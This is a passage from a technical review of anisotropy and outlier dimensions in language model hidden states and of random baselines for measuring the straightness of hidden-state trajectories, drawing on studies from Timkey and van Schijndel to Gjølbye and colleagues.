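An offset can also be spread evenly across all dimensions, with no rogue dimension. If each of the 768 coordinates has a mean of 3.6, the offset vector again has length 100 and the average cosine is still 0.93. Deleting a handful of coordinates would then barely change the cosine, but centring would still remove the offset.

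### Which trajectory measures each cause affects

A constant offset cancels in the steps between states, as in the four-point example earlier, so path length, directness and turning angles stay the same. PCA results do not change either, because PCA subtracts the mean. The offset does change the norms, the cosine similarities between states and any spectrum computed without centring.

The offset cancels exactly only for raw states. In the example, it raises the root mean square of a state from 1 to about 3.7. RMSNorm then divides every state by about 3.7, so all steps become that many times shorter than they would be without the offset. Directness and turning angles hardly change, because all states shrink by nearly the same factor. A larger offset in one layer is therefore enough to make path lengths after normalization differ between two layers.

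A coordinate with extreme variance affects all of these measures. In the example, it accounts for 93% of the squared length of every step. If the states are independent, the average turning angle stays at 120 degrees, but the individual angles spread towards both extremes. If two successive steps each move by 95 along the extreme coordinate, a typical amount, the turning angle is about 39 degrees when they move the same way and 158 degrees when they move in opposite ways. If the value of the coordinate rises steadily over a text, the path looks straight regardless of the other 767 coordinates. If the value jumps at every full stop, each full stop adds two long steps.

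An offset also changes what cosine similarity measures. If the offset $m$ is much longer than the remaining parts $x$ and $y$ of two states, then

$$\cos(m+x,\,m+y) \approx 1-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\|m\|^2}$$

The cosine then depends on the distance between the remaining parts, but varies only within a narrow range just below 1. A researcher who interprets it as the angle between the remaining parts will be misled.

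### Rival definitions of anisotropy

The usual definition of anisotropy, from Ethayarajh (2019), is the expected cosine similarity of two randomly sampled tokens. By this definition, the example with a mean of 100 is highly anisotropic and the one with a standard deviation of 100 is not anisotropic at all.

Other definitions disagree. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, compare two of them. The older one, Iso, takes a set of vectors $e_i$ and a set of unit directions $c$, and computes

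$$\text{Iso} = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c)=\sum_i \exp(c\cdot e_i)$$

The directions are the eigenvectors of the uncentred matrix of the vectors. Iso is close to 1 if the vectors spread equally in all directions and close to 0 if they lean strongly towards one. It falls almost to 0 in both altered examples. The exponential also makes Iso depend on scale, so doubling the length of every vector changes the result. IsoScore, a newer measure, uses only the covariance matrix and ignores the mean, so the offset example would score as isotropic and the example with extreme variance as strongly anisotropic. The top-direction share, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call anisotropy, is high for both.

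Two papers can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same states are anisotropic if they define anisotropy differently, so a claim of anisotropy is informative only with its definition. The average cosine measures only how far the states are offset from the origin.

### The cosine, coordinate by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel asked how many coordinates produce the high average. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so each coordinate $i$ has its own contribution:

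$$\text{CC}_i(u,v)=\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Coordinate $i$'s share of the anisotropy is the average of $\text{CC}_i$ over many random pairs, divided by the average cosine. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

Timkey and van Schijndel applied this to GPT-2 and XLNet, which predict text, and to BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in masked words. All four models have 12 layers and hidden states with 768 coordinates. The researchers drew 500,000 random pairs from 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, in sequences of 128 tokens.

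They then tested whether the top coordinates also determine which pairs look similar. They removed the one or three coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed all the cosines and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation $r^2$ is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the recomputed cosines account for. The table gives results for the two most anisotropic layers of each model.

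| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Shares of the top three coordinates | $r^2$ without the top coordinate | $r^2$ without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.64 | 28%, 27%, 27% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76%, 13%, 8% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 10 | 0.40 | 82%, 0.4%, 0.3% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88%, 0.3%, 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 7 | 0.71 | 73%, 19%, 3% | 0.61 | 0.24 |
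| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66%, 26%, 2% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 10 | 0.89 | 99%, 0%, 0% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6%, 0.1%, 0% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

One to three coordinates out of 768 contribute most of the average cosine in every row. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, the average cosines were 0.13 or less, and no coordinate contributed more than 11% of them. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top five coordinates from the four transformers, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer. They concluded that anisotropy is an artifact of a few coordinates, not a property of the whole space.

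The most extreme case was coordinate 667 in the last layer of XLNet, with a mean of 180. The other coordinates averaged −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If coordinate 667 were constant, the average cosine would be about 0.99. The measured value was 0.884, so the coordinate must vary a good deal between tokens. Without that coordinate, $r^2$ in that layer was only 0.03.

### What a low $r^2$ can and cannot prove

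Timkey and van Schijndel interpret a low $r^2$ as evidence that the top coordinate drives the variation in cosine similarity. The 768-coordinate example is a reason to be more cautious. Its top coordinate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, so it varies no more than any other, yet removing it gives an $r^2$ of only about 0.5. With that coordinate included, the cosine depends on the distance between the remaining parts of the two states, and so on their norms as well as the angle between them. Removing it leaves a cosine that depends only on the angle. In real states the norms vary more than in Gaussian noise, which can push $r^2$ lower still.

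A constant offset cancels in Euclidean distance, so distances separate the two causes better than cosines do. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis with distances, this time removing the coordinates with the highest variance. In BERT's last layer, $r^2$ was 0.99 for distances and 0.21 for cosines. No single coordinate dominated the distances, so the coordinate that supplied 69% of the average cosine must have acted mainly as an offset. In layers 3 to 10 of GPT-2, removing the three coordinates with the highest variance left an $r^2$ between 0.002 and 0.26. Distances in those layers therefore depend almost entirely on three coordinates, and centring cannot fix this.

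In the published tables, the Euclidean results for RoBERTa and XLNet repeat the cosine results digit for digit. This looks like a copying error, so only the Euclidean results for GPT-2 and BERT are usable. The results for removing three coordinates are also identical to those for removing five in every transformer layer.

Some of these rogue dimensions may come from the first token. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the coordinate with the highest variance in each layer and found that its extreme values often belonged to the token at position 0 or to full stops. Suppose a coordinate is 3,000 at the first token of each 128-token sequence and close to 0 at the other 127. That one token gives the coordinate a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 264. Massive activations have this pattern, and removing the spike tokens would remove the effect. But the first token cannot explain all of the similarity,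 because in layers 2 to 11 pairs of other tokens still had an average cosine of 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa, compared with more than 0.99 for pairs of first tokens.

### Dominant coordinates and the model's predictions

If a few coordinates dominate the similarity of states, they might also dominate what the model does. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers. They compared the model's probabilities for the next or masked word with the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The importance of coordinate $i$ is the average over $n$ inputs:

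$$I_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} D_{\text{KL}}\big[P(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid h_i=0)\big]$$

On average over 10,000 distributions per model, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet changed the predictions very little. Zeroing one of these rogue dimensions often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but the effect was small relative to the dimension's share of the cosine. This mismatch was smaller in BERT. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the cosine between raw states therefore mostly reflects coordinates that have little effect on the predictions.

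### What standardization recovered

The same study asked whether the suppressed coordinates contain useful information. People had rated the similarity of word pairs in four standard datasets, and Timkey and van Schijndel compared these ratings with similarities computed from the models. They represented each word by its average state over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, which gave 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. They tried four corrections:

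- **Standardization** subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It worked best and improved the agreement with human ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT.
- **Centring** subtracts only the mean. It helped substantially in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have exceptionally high variance.
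- **All-but-the-top** subtracts the mean and then removes the strongest principal components, here seven. It generally helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. The result depended heavily on the number of components.
- **Rank correlation** replaces each coordinate's value by its rank within the state. It helped in all layers, though often less than standardization or all-but-the-top.

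The failure of centring in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet is the second case of the worked example in real models.

Earlier studies had found that agreement with human similarity judgements drops sharply in the last layers, and had inferred that these layers are too specialized for prediction to represent word meaning. After standardization, however, the late layers agreed with the human ratings about as well as the middle layers or better, so a few coordinates had been hiding the information. Comparing raw distances across layers in a trajectory study could lead to the same mistake.

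The tests used averaged states of single words, so they show that word meaning survives in the ordinary coordinates, but not that standardized distances between successive tokens of one text are meaningful.

Measures that square each difference are especially sensitive to extreme values. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews proposals to use ranks or the sum of absolute differences instead. In the example with a standard deviation of 100, the extreme coordinate supplies 93% of the squared distance but only about 12% of the sum of absolute differences, which is still ninety times the share of an average coordinate.

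### Offsets in newer models

Large recent models have high average cosines too. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) covers five model families, including BLOOM, XGLM and Qwen3. The average cosine between random pairs of hidden states rose above 0.85 in the middle layers of every model, though in XGLM-4.5B it dipped to 0.57 partway through the network. In the 2021 study, the averages for GPT-2's layers 1 to 11 lay between 0.46 and 0.64. An average above 0.85 suggests a common offset, but it alone does not show whether that offset lies in a few coordinates or all of them.

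Averaging makes an offset more prominent. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) studies how attention changes the centroid of each vocabulary item from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen3 14B. An item's centroid is its average state over all its occurrences in a body of text. In the 768-coordinate example with an offset of 100, averaging 100 independent occurrences leaves the offset unchanged and cuts the noise variance to a hundredth. This raises the cosine from 0.93 between two single states to 0.999 between two centroids. For this kind of reason, Adler and colleagues compute all their measures after centring, and they found that leaving out rogue dimensions also improved their predictions. The same problem affects any trajectory built by averaging the states within each sentence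 or turn.

Token embeddings can also have offsets. Among six recent models in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had about sixty times as much anisotropy in its token embeddings as the next most anisotropic model. An offset measured in one model is therefore a poor guide to the offset in another. The result does not carry over directly to hidden states, because every layer adds to the embeddings.

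The most extreme value comes from a Mamba model, which has no attention and instead updates a fixed-size recurrent state at each token. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, ran sentences through a 130-million-parameter version and compared the final states. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average cosine was 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 0.000044. The first coordinates of the states for "The cat sat on the mat" and a sentence about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

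A small classifier trained on these states to judge whether sentences are grammatical gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. Wagh and Singh conclude that its input was effectively constant, which is too strong, because a cosine of 0.9999 means that the varying part of a state is still about 1% as long as the common offset. The same type of state gave 79% accuracy on a sentiment task, which a constant input could not do. The best method tried with Mamba reached 84%. Wagh and Singh did not test whether centring the states first would fix the grammar classifier.

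The paper also reports inconsistent similarities for the output vectors that Mamba computes from its recurrent state. With these vectors averaged over each sentence, one analysis found a mean cosine of 0.45 among ten unrelated sentences, and another found 0.997 over 1,500 sentence pairs. The topics of the sentences may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. The result comes from one small model and concerns its recurrent state, which differs from the residual stream of a transformer.

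### How training could produce an offset

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trace one offset to Adam, the optimizer that most developers use to train language models. Their argument concerns output embeddings, the vectors $e_i$ that turn the final hidden state $h$ into a score $e_i\cdot h$ for each token $i$. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the true next token is $t$, plain gradient descent changes the output embeddings by

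$$\Delta e_i = \eta\,(\delta_{it}-p_i)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for the others. The true token's vector moves towards $h$, and all the others move away from it. The probabilities add up to 1, so the changes add up to zero, and the mean embedding never moves.

Adam divides each change by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. For output embeddings, this average is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs in the training text, so rare tokens take larger steps. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the true one. Gradient descent moves their embeddings by $+0.5h$, $-0.3h$ and $-0.2h$ (times the learning rate), where $h$ is the hidden state. These changes sum to zero. If the third token is a hundred times rarer than the other two, Adam makes its step 10 times larger relative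 to theirs. The changes become $+0.5h$, $-0.3h$ and $-2h$, and the mean embedding moves by $-0.6h$. Real updates use running averages, but they fail to cancel for the same reason.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this with Coupled Adam, a variant of Adam that uses the same average of squared gradients for every token. In nine settings with models of 125 to 760 million parameters, standard Adam gave a mean output embedding 63–82% as long as a typical embedding, and Coupled Adam cut this to 1–3%. In models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, the ratio fell from 40–45% to 3–14%. If all embeddings are about equally long, the average cosine between them is roughly the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 82% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.67 and a ratio of 3% to about 0.001.

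Training the embeddings with plain gradient descent and momentum also kept the mean near the origin, as the derivation predicts. The offset that remained under Coupled Adam grew with model size and the amount of training text. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that this offset comes from weight tying, which uses one matrix for both input and output embeddings, but they did not test this.

Coupled Adam had only a small benefit for prediction. For the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it lowered the test loss from 3.03 to 2.97. The larger models did slightly worse with it at the usual amount of training text, and better by only about 0.002 with four times as much. The offset makes embeddings harder to compare, but models can perform well with it.

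The reason is visible in a second paper by the same group. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, subtract the mean embedding $\mu$ from every output embedding during training. Each token's score then changes by the same amount:

$$(e_i-\mu)\cdot h = e_i\cdot h-\mu\cdot h$$

An offset shared by all the output embeddings adds the same constant to every score, so it changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, it therefore cannot cause an offset in the hidden states.

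More plausibly, a direction shared by the hidden states shifts the mean output embedding, rather than the reverse. Every change to an output embedding is a multiple of a hidden state, so changes to the mean can accumulate over training if the hidden states share a direction, whereas they would largely average out if the directions were random. This fits with what Stollenwerk and colleagues found in training runs with strongly anisotropic embeddings, where the mean embedding and the hidden states lay partly along the same line. In models with weight tying, an offset in the embeddings could also enter the hidden states directly, because the residual stream starts from the input embeddings.

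### Other accounts of the origin

Other researchers look for the cause in the architecture or in language itself. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that attributes anisotropy to the attention mechanism, independently of the training objective. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite Machina and Mercer's *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers* (2024), which finds that large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models and attributes this to the absence of weight tying. If Machina and Mercer are right, attention alone is not enough to cause anisotropy.

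Bernas and colleagues tracked the input embeddings of several models over the later part of training and found that frequent tokens stay closer to their average position than rare tokens do. The correlation between a token's log frequency and its mean distance from that position was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models. It was weaker in EuroBERT, at −0.2 for the smaller model and about +0.1 for the larger.

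Their theory assumes that embeddings lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. For two points on such a surface, a path of length $r$ along it and the straight line of length $t$ between them satisfy

$$t^2 \approx r^2-\tfrac{1}{12}\,\kappa\,r^4$$

where $\kappa$ measures the curvature. If most tokens stay within a small radius, the last term is negligible, and the sample looks flat even if the surface is curved. The vectors then appear to occupy a few straight directions. As a test, they extracted a few main directions from the models' activations during training. The training gradients were concentrated in these directions much more than in the same number of directions at right angles to them. This supports the claim that training reinforces directions the model already uses, but it does not establish that frequency started the process.

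This account explains why variance concentrates in a few directions, while the argument about Adam explains why the mean moves away from the origin. The two are compatible because they explain different kinds of anisotropy. Bernas and colleagues also question whether anisotropy is a defect. They cite work showing that perfectly isotropic states would not always suit a model that has to sort inputs into clusters, and a study in which encouraging anisotropy during training sometimes worked better.

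### Outlier dimensions as a default towards frequent tokens

An offset in the hidden states, unlike one in the output embeddings, changes the model's predictions. If every final state contains the vector $m$, each token $i$ receives a fixed score $e_i\cdot m$ in addition to the context's contribution. This score differs between tokens, so it acts as a constant bias toward some of them.

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen et al., 2025) found that many models use extreme coordinates in this way. The study ran eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and recorded the last-layer state from which the model predicts the next token. It ranked the absolute values of all coordinates over all passages and counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median absolute value was in the top 1%, so an outlier dimension is extreme for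 at least half of all inputs. This excludes coordinates that are extreme only at the first token, which a criterion based on means or variances can include.

They then set all the outlier dimensions to zero at once and measured how often the model's most probable token was the correct one.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted without them |
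|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

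Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed the accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions made the predictions more varied, and keeping only the outlier dimensions made them less varied. With only those dimensions, Pythia 12B predicted 195 distinct tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was still right 4.7% of the time, because "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

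Macocco and colleagues next asked why a model does not always predict "the". In passages for which Pythia 12B predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the score of "the", the same as in passages for which it predicted "the". The remaining coordinates added even more to the score of "States". The outlier dimensions therefore behave like a constant that favours frequent tokens, and the other coordinates must outweigh it when the context calls for another token.

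Pythia 12B seems to learn this preference for frequent words first and move it into a few dedicated coordinates later. After 500 training steps, it already predicted frequent words too often but had only one outlier dimension. After 4,000 steps it had 38, of which 11 were still outlier dimensions at the end of training. Removing them did not reduce accuracy much until later in training. At step 16,000, it lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 34.3%.

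Outlier dimensions often favour frequent tokens, but not in every model. In OPT and Gemma, they contributed almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they appeared to favour, and removing them hardly mattered. In Stable LM, removing them mattered a great deal, but it made the predictions less varied, and the dimensions favoured no particular token. An earlier study by Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which tended to predict more frequent tokens without the extreme coordinates. Macocco and colleagues suggest that BERT's architecture or the earlier study's way of selecting coordinates may explain the difference.

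The results of Macocco and colleagues also seem to conflict with those of Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that dominant coordinates hardly influence GPT-2 and XLNet, but the experiments differ. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time in small models and chose coordinates by their share of the cosine similarity. Macocco and colleagues zeroed up to 38 together in much larger models and chose them by their median size. A few dozen coordinates can matter jointly even if each one matters little. Neither study shows that rogue dimensions in general are useless or indispensable.

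The last layer is largely free of massive activations, but in six of the eight models it has many more outlier dimensions than the layers before it. Most of them appear only near the end of the network, and in several models the final norm's gains help enlarge them. A last-layer trajectory from a Llama 3 model, such as Anderson's, therefore avoids the spike at the first token but is likely to contain outlier dimensions. Their constant part cancels in the steps, but the varying part remains, and in many of these dimensions the value correlates with the frequency of the predicted token. Long steps could then partly reflect alternation between common and rare words, which happens whatever the model is reasoning about.

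## How straight or curved is a trajectory when nothing directs it?

A path of 100 steps between unrelated states has a directness of 0.01 and turns by about 120 degrees at every state. A reader who didn't know this could take the same numbers as evidence that a model wanders and keeps reversing course. Any claim that a trajectory is direct, curved or slowing down therefore needs a baseline, the value of the same measure on a path that nothing directs.

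### Directness

In thousands of dimensions, independent random vectors are almost exactly at right angles, unless a few coordinates dominate them. When they are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives the directness to expect from a trajectory that nothing directs. The offset shared by all the hidden states cancels when one state is subtracted from the next, so it can be left out.

Suppose that successive states are independent and that each lies at a distance $r$ from the mean. Any two of them are $\sqrt2\,r$ apart. Each of the $N$ steps has this length, and so does the straight line from the first state to the last:

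$$D = \frac{\sqrt2\,r}{N\sqrt2\,r} = \frac{1}{N}$$

In a random walk, the steps are independent instead of the states. Each state is the previous one plus a random step of length $s$. The steps are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up and the walk ends $\sqrt N\,s$ from its start:

$$D = \frac{\sqrt N\,s}{N s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

Directness falls as a text gets longer, even if the states keep moving in the same way. After 100 steps, it is 0.01 for independent states and 0.1 for a random walk. After 10,000 steps, these values are 0.0001 and 0.01.

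### Turning angle

Three successive states form a triangle, and the turning angle at the middle state is 180 degrees minus the triangle's interior angle there. If the states are independent draws from one distribution, they are interchangeable, so all three interior angles have the same average. The angles add up to 180 degrees, so each averages 60 and the turning angle averages 120. This holds in any number of dimensions and for any distribution, provided the states are distinct, so rogue dimensions cannot change it. The result is easy to check, because shuffling the recorded states of a trajectory also gives an expected average of 120 degrees.

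The average cosine between successive steps is less fixed. Three successive states form a triangle, and the cosines of a triangle's interior angles add up to more than 1 and at most 1.5, so independent states give an average between −0.5 and −0.33. The average is close to −0.5 if many coordinates contribute equally and close to −0.33 if one coordinate dominates. Anderson's coherence of about −0.4 is in this range, so it could come from independent successive states.

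In a random walk, successive steps are at right angles, so the cosine is 0 and the turning angle is 90 degrees.

Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so real states should fall between these two cases. A simple model for this is a stationary process, whose statistics do not change over time, with a correlation of $a^k$ between states $k$ tokens apart. If $V$ is the average squared distance of a state from the mean, then

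$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s_t\|^2 = 2V(1-a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[s_t\cdot s_{t+1}] = V(a-1-a^2+a) = -V(1-a)^2$$

and dividing the second by the first gives

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1-a}{2}$$

*The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for a first-order autoregressive process, in which each state is $a$ times the previous one plus random noise. The directness of an $N$-step path is $\frac1N\sqrt{(1-a^N)/(1-a)}$.

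| Path | Directness after 100 steps | Average cosine of successive steps | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states | 0.010 | −0.50 | 120° |
| Stationary process, $a=0.5$ | 0.014 | −0.25 | 104° |
| Stationary process, $a=0.9$ | 0.032 | −0.05 | 93° |
| Random walk | 0.10 | 0 | 90° |

None of these paths turns by less than 90 degrees on average. An angle below 90 degrees means steps tend to continue in the direction of the previous one, which is evidence of a directed path. An angle between 90 and 120 degrees shows only how similar neighbouring states are.

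The sampling rate also affects the angle. With $a=0.9$, keeping every tenth state lowers the correlation between neighbours to $0.9^{10}=0.35$ and raises the angle from 93 to 109 degrees. Xu and colleagues found that slower sampling gave higher curvature in every layer of WavLM, a neural network for speech. Their simulations showed that measurement noise distorts angles computed directly from the data. Hidden states have no measurement noise, but the part of a state that concerns only the current token has a similar effect. If it varies independently from token to token, it pushes the angle towards 120 degrees, even if the rest of the state changes smoothly.

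### Speed

A trajectory whose steps become shorter seems to settle on something, such as an answer. Averaging produces the same pattern from noise. Let $m_t$ be the mean of the first $t$ vectors in a sequence of independent vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$ Each new vector changes the mean by

$$m_t-m_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-m_{t-1}}{t}$$

The distance between $x_t$ and the old mean stays about the same, so the step length falls as $1/t$. The mean moves ten times less at the hundredth vector than at the tenth. Successive steps are at right angles, as in a random walk, but the directness after 100 steps is 0.21, twice that of the random walk.

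An attention head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens computes a running mean of their value vectors, so part of the residual stream can slow down as a text grows longer, whether or not the model is getting closer to an answer. An analysis that averages all the states up to each token adds the same slowdown to the whole trajectory.

### Are harder problems solved along straighter paths?

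Directness depends on length, so it is hard to compare between easy and difficult problems. Gjølbye and colleagues studied this with 500 competitive programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. They compared six reasoning-trained models with matched instruction-tuned models, for example QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each model attempted each problem five times. For the reasoning models, the trajectory covers the marked thinking block, and for the others it covers the text before the answer.

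They estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models, using the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It assumes that model $j$ solves problem $i$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_j-b_i)$, where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The estimates correlated moderately with existing labels (rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.56).

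The correction for length is a regression, fitted separately for each model and layer:

$$\bar D_i = \beta_0+\beta_1\log N_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\bar D_i$ is the average directness on problem $i$ and $N_i$ is the average number of tokens. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ shows whether the path was more or less direct than the model's usual path of that length. The corrected result is the rank correlation between this residual and the difficulty $b_i$.

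Without the correction, harder problems seemed to have much less direct paths. On the programming problems, the median correlation for the reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. The table gives the corrected medians for all three areas.

| Area | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
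| Logic puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe this as a change of sign in all three areas. That description fits the programming problems and the puzzles, but in mathematics the negative correlation mostly disappears, and it stays slightly negative for the instruction-tuned models. The two kinds of models differ clearly only in programming.

Measures of dimension also depend on length. For the reasoning models on programming problems, the correlation between difficulty and the number of components needed for 90% of the variance fell from +0.65 to +0.18 after the correction. If states are independent, each new one adds another direction, so the measured dimension grows with length.

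### How well the corrected result holds up

The programming result is consistent across layers, and several other checks support it. The correlation remained among correct attempts alone (+0.40), though it was much weaker among incorrect ones (+0.10). Moving the boundary between reasoning and answer changed the reasoning models' correlations by at most 0.028. For one model, using 30 attempts per problem gave a correlation of +0.51, compared with an average of +0.44 for random subsets of five.

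The form of the correction is a weaker point. Both baselines are power laws, so $\log D$ falls along a straight line as $\log N$ grows, with slope −1 for independent states and −1/2 for a random walk. The main correction instead fits a straight line to $D$ itself, which is a curve in $\log N$ under either baseline. Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives and measured how well each agreed with the main correction on the corrected correlations:

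| Alternative correction | Agreement for directness | Agreement for curvature variability |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on $N^{-1/2}$, the form for a random walk | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| Regression of $\log D$ on $\log N$, which fits any power law | −0.003 | +0.95 |
| Comparison within groups of similar length | −0.62 | +0.50 |

They report that the gap between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on programming problems remained under all four corrections but changed in size, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The low agreement means that the two groups cannot have been equally well separated under every correction. If every reasoning model had stayed above every instruction-tuned model under two corrections, the agreement across those models would have been about +0.5 or higher.

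Curvature variability is the standard deviation of the Menger curvature along a path. The researchers call it more stable than directness, and the models' results did agree better across corrections. But for reasoning models on programming problems, its median correlation with difficulty was −0.50, −0.46 and −0.25 under three of the corrections and almost zero (−0.02) under the fourth.

A positive corrected correlation also has a simpler possible explanation than a more purposeful path. If the states fluctuate around a mean without a lasting drift, the endpoints of a long path are about equally far apart whatever its length, and

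$$D\times N \approx \frac{\text{distance between the endpoints}}{\text{average step length}}$$

At a given length, directness then rises if the steps get shorter, for example because the text repeats itself more. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the correlation on programming problems was present in the first 10% of the reasoning and changed by less than 0.05 after that. This result is at least as consistent with a property that the text has throughout, such as its typical step length, as with a path that heads towards a solution. Reporting step length alongside directness would help to separate these explanations.

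The researchers also looked for a cause. A linear classifier can partly read a problem's difficulty from the hidden states, so they removed the directions the classifier used and measured directness again. The correlation stayed the same to three decimal places. But this test had little chance of finding an effect, because directness depends on distances across all 3,584 coordinates of the model they used, and removing a few ordinary directions hardly changes those distances. A more informative test added the difficulty direction to the states during generation, which changed the correlation no more than adding a random direction did.

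Three small language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt accounted statistically for most of the link between difficulty and corrected directness. The labels and the trajectories come from the same text, so this does not show which causes which.

### Straightening across layers

Research on turning angles started with vision. Hénaff and colleagues found in 2019 that the human visual system turns the jagged sequence of images in a video into a straighter path. They proposed that this makes the next moment easier to predict by extrapolation. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, tested the same idea on language models. The turning angle was close to chance level in the early layers and lowest in the middle ones,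 particularly for predictable sentences.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, repeated the measurement in Gemma-2-27B on 600 narrative passages. They defined straightening as the average turning angle in the first layer minus that in a later layer. Straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25 and diminished when they shuffled the tokens within each passage, which keeps the words but destroys their meaning. The architecture alone therefore cannot explain the effect. Xu and colleagues found something similar in WavLM, where the angle fell by about 40 degrees across the layers of the trained network but not the untrained one.

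The control does not show that the model extrapolates. Suppose that a guess for the next step is a multiple $c$ of the last one and that both steps have length $s$. The squared error is

$$\|s_{t+1}-c\,s_t\|^2 = s^2(1-2c\cos\theta+c^2)$$

Suppose we predict the next step as $c$ times the last one, where both steps have length $s$ and the turning angle between them is $\theta$. The best choice is $c=\cos\theta$, which leaves a squared error of $s^2(1-\cos^2\theta)$. At 120 degrees, the best guess is to go back half a step, which removes a quarter of the error compared with guessing no movement. At 90 degrees, the last step doesn't help predict the next one. Repeating the last step in full is better than guessing no movement only if the turning angle is below 60 degrees.

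When the angle between successive steps falls from 120 towards 90 degrees, the last step becomes less useful for extrapolation. The fall does show that neighbouring states have become more alike, which happens when layers mix earlier tokens into each state. This effect should be stronger in natural text than in shuffled text, because neighbouring words in natural text are related. Reporting only the change in angle since the first layer leaves out the absolute angle, which a reader needs to judge whether a path became predictable or just smoother.

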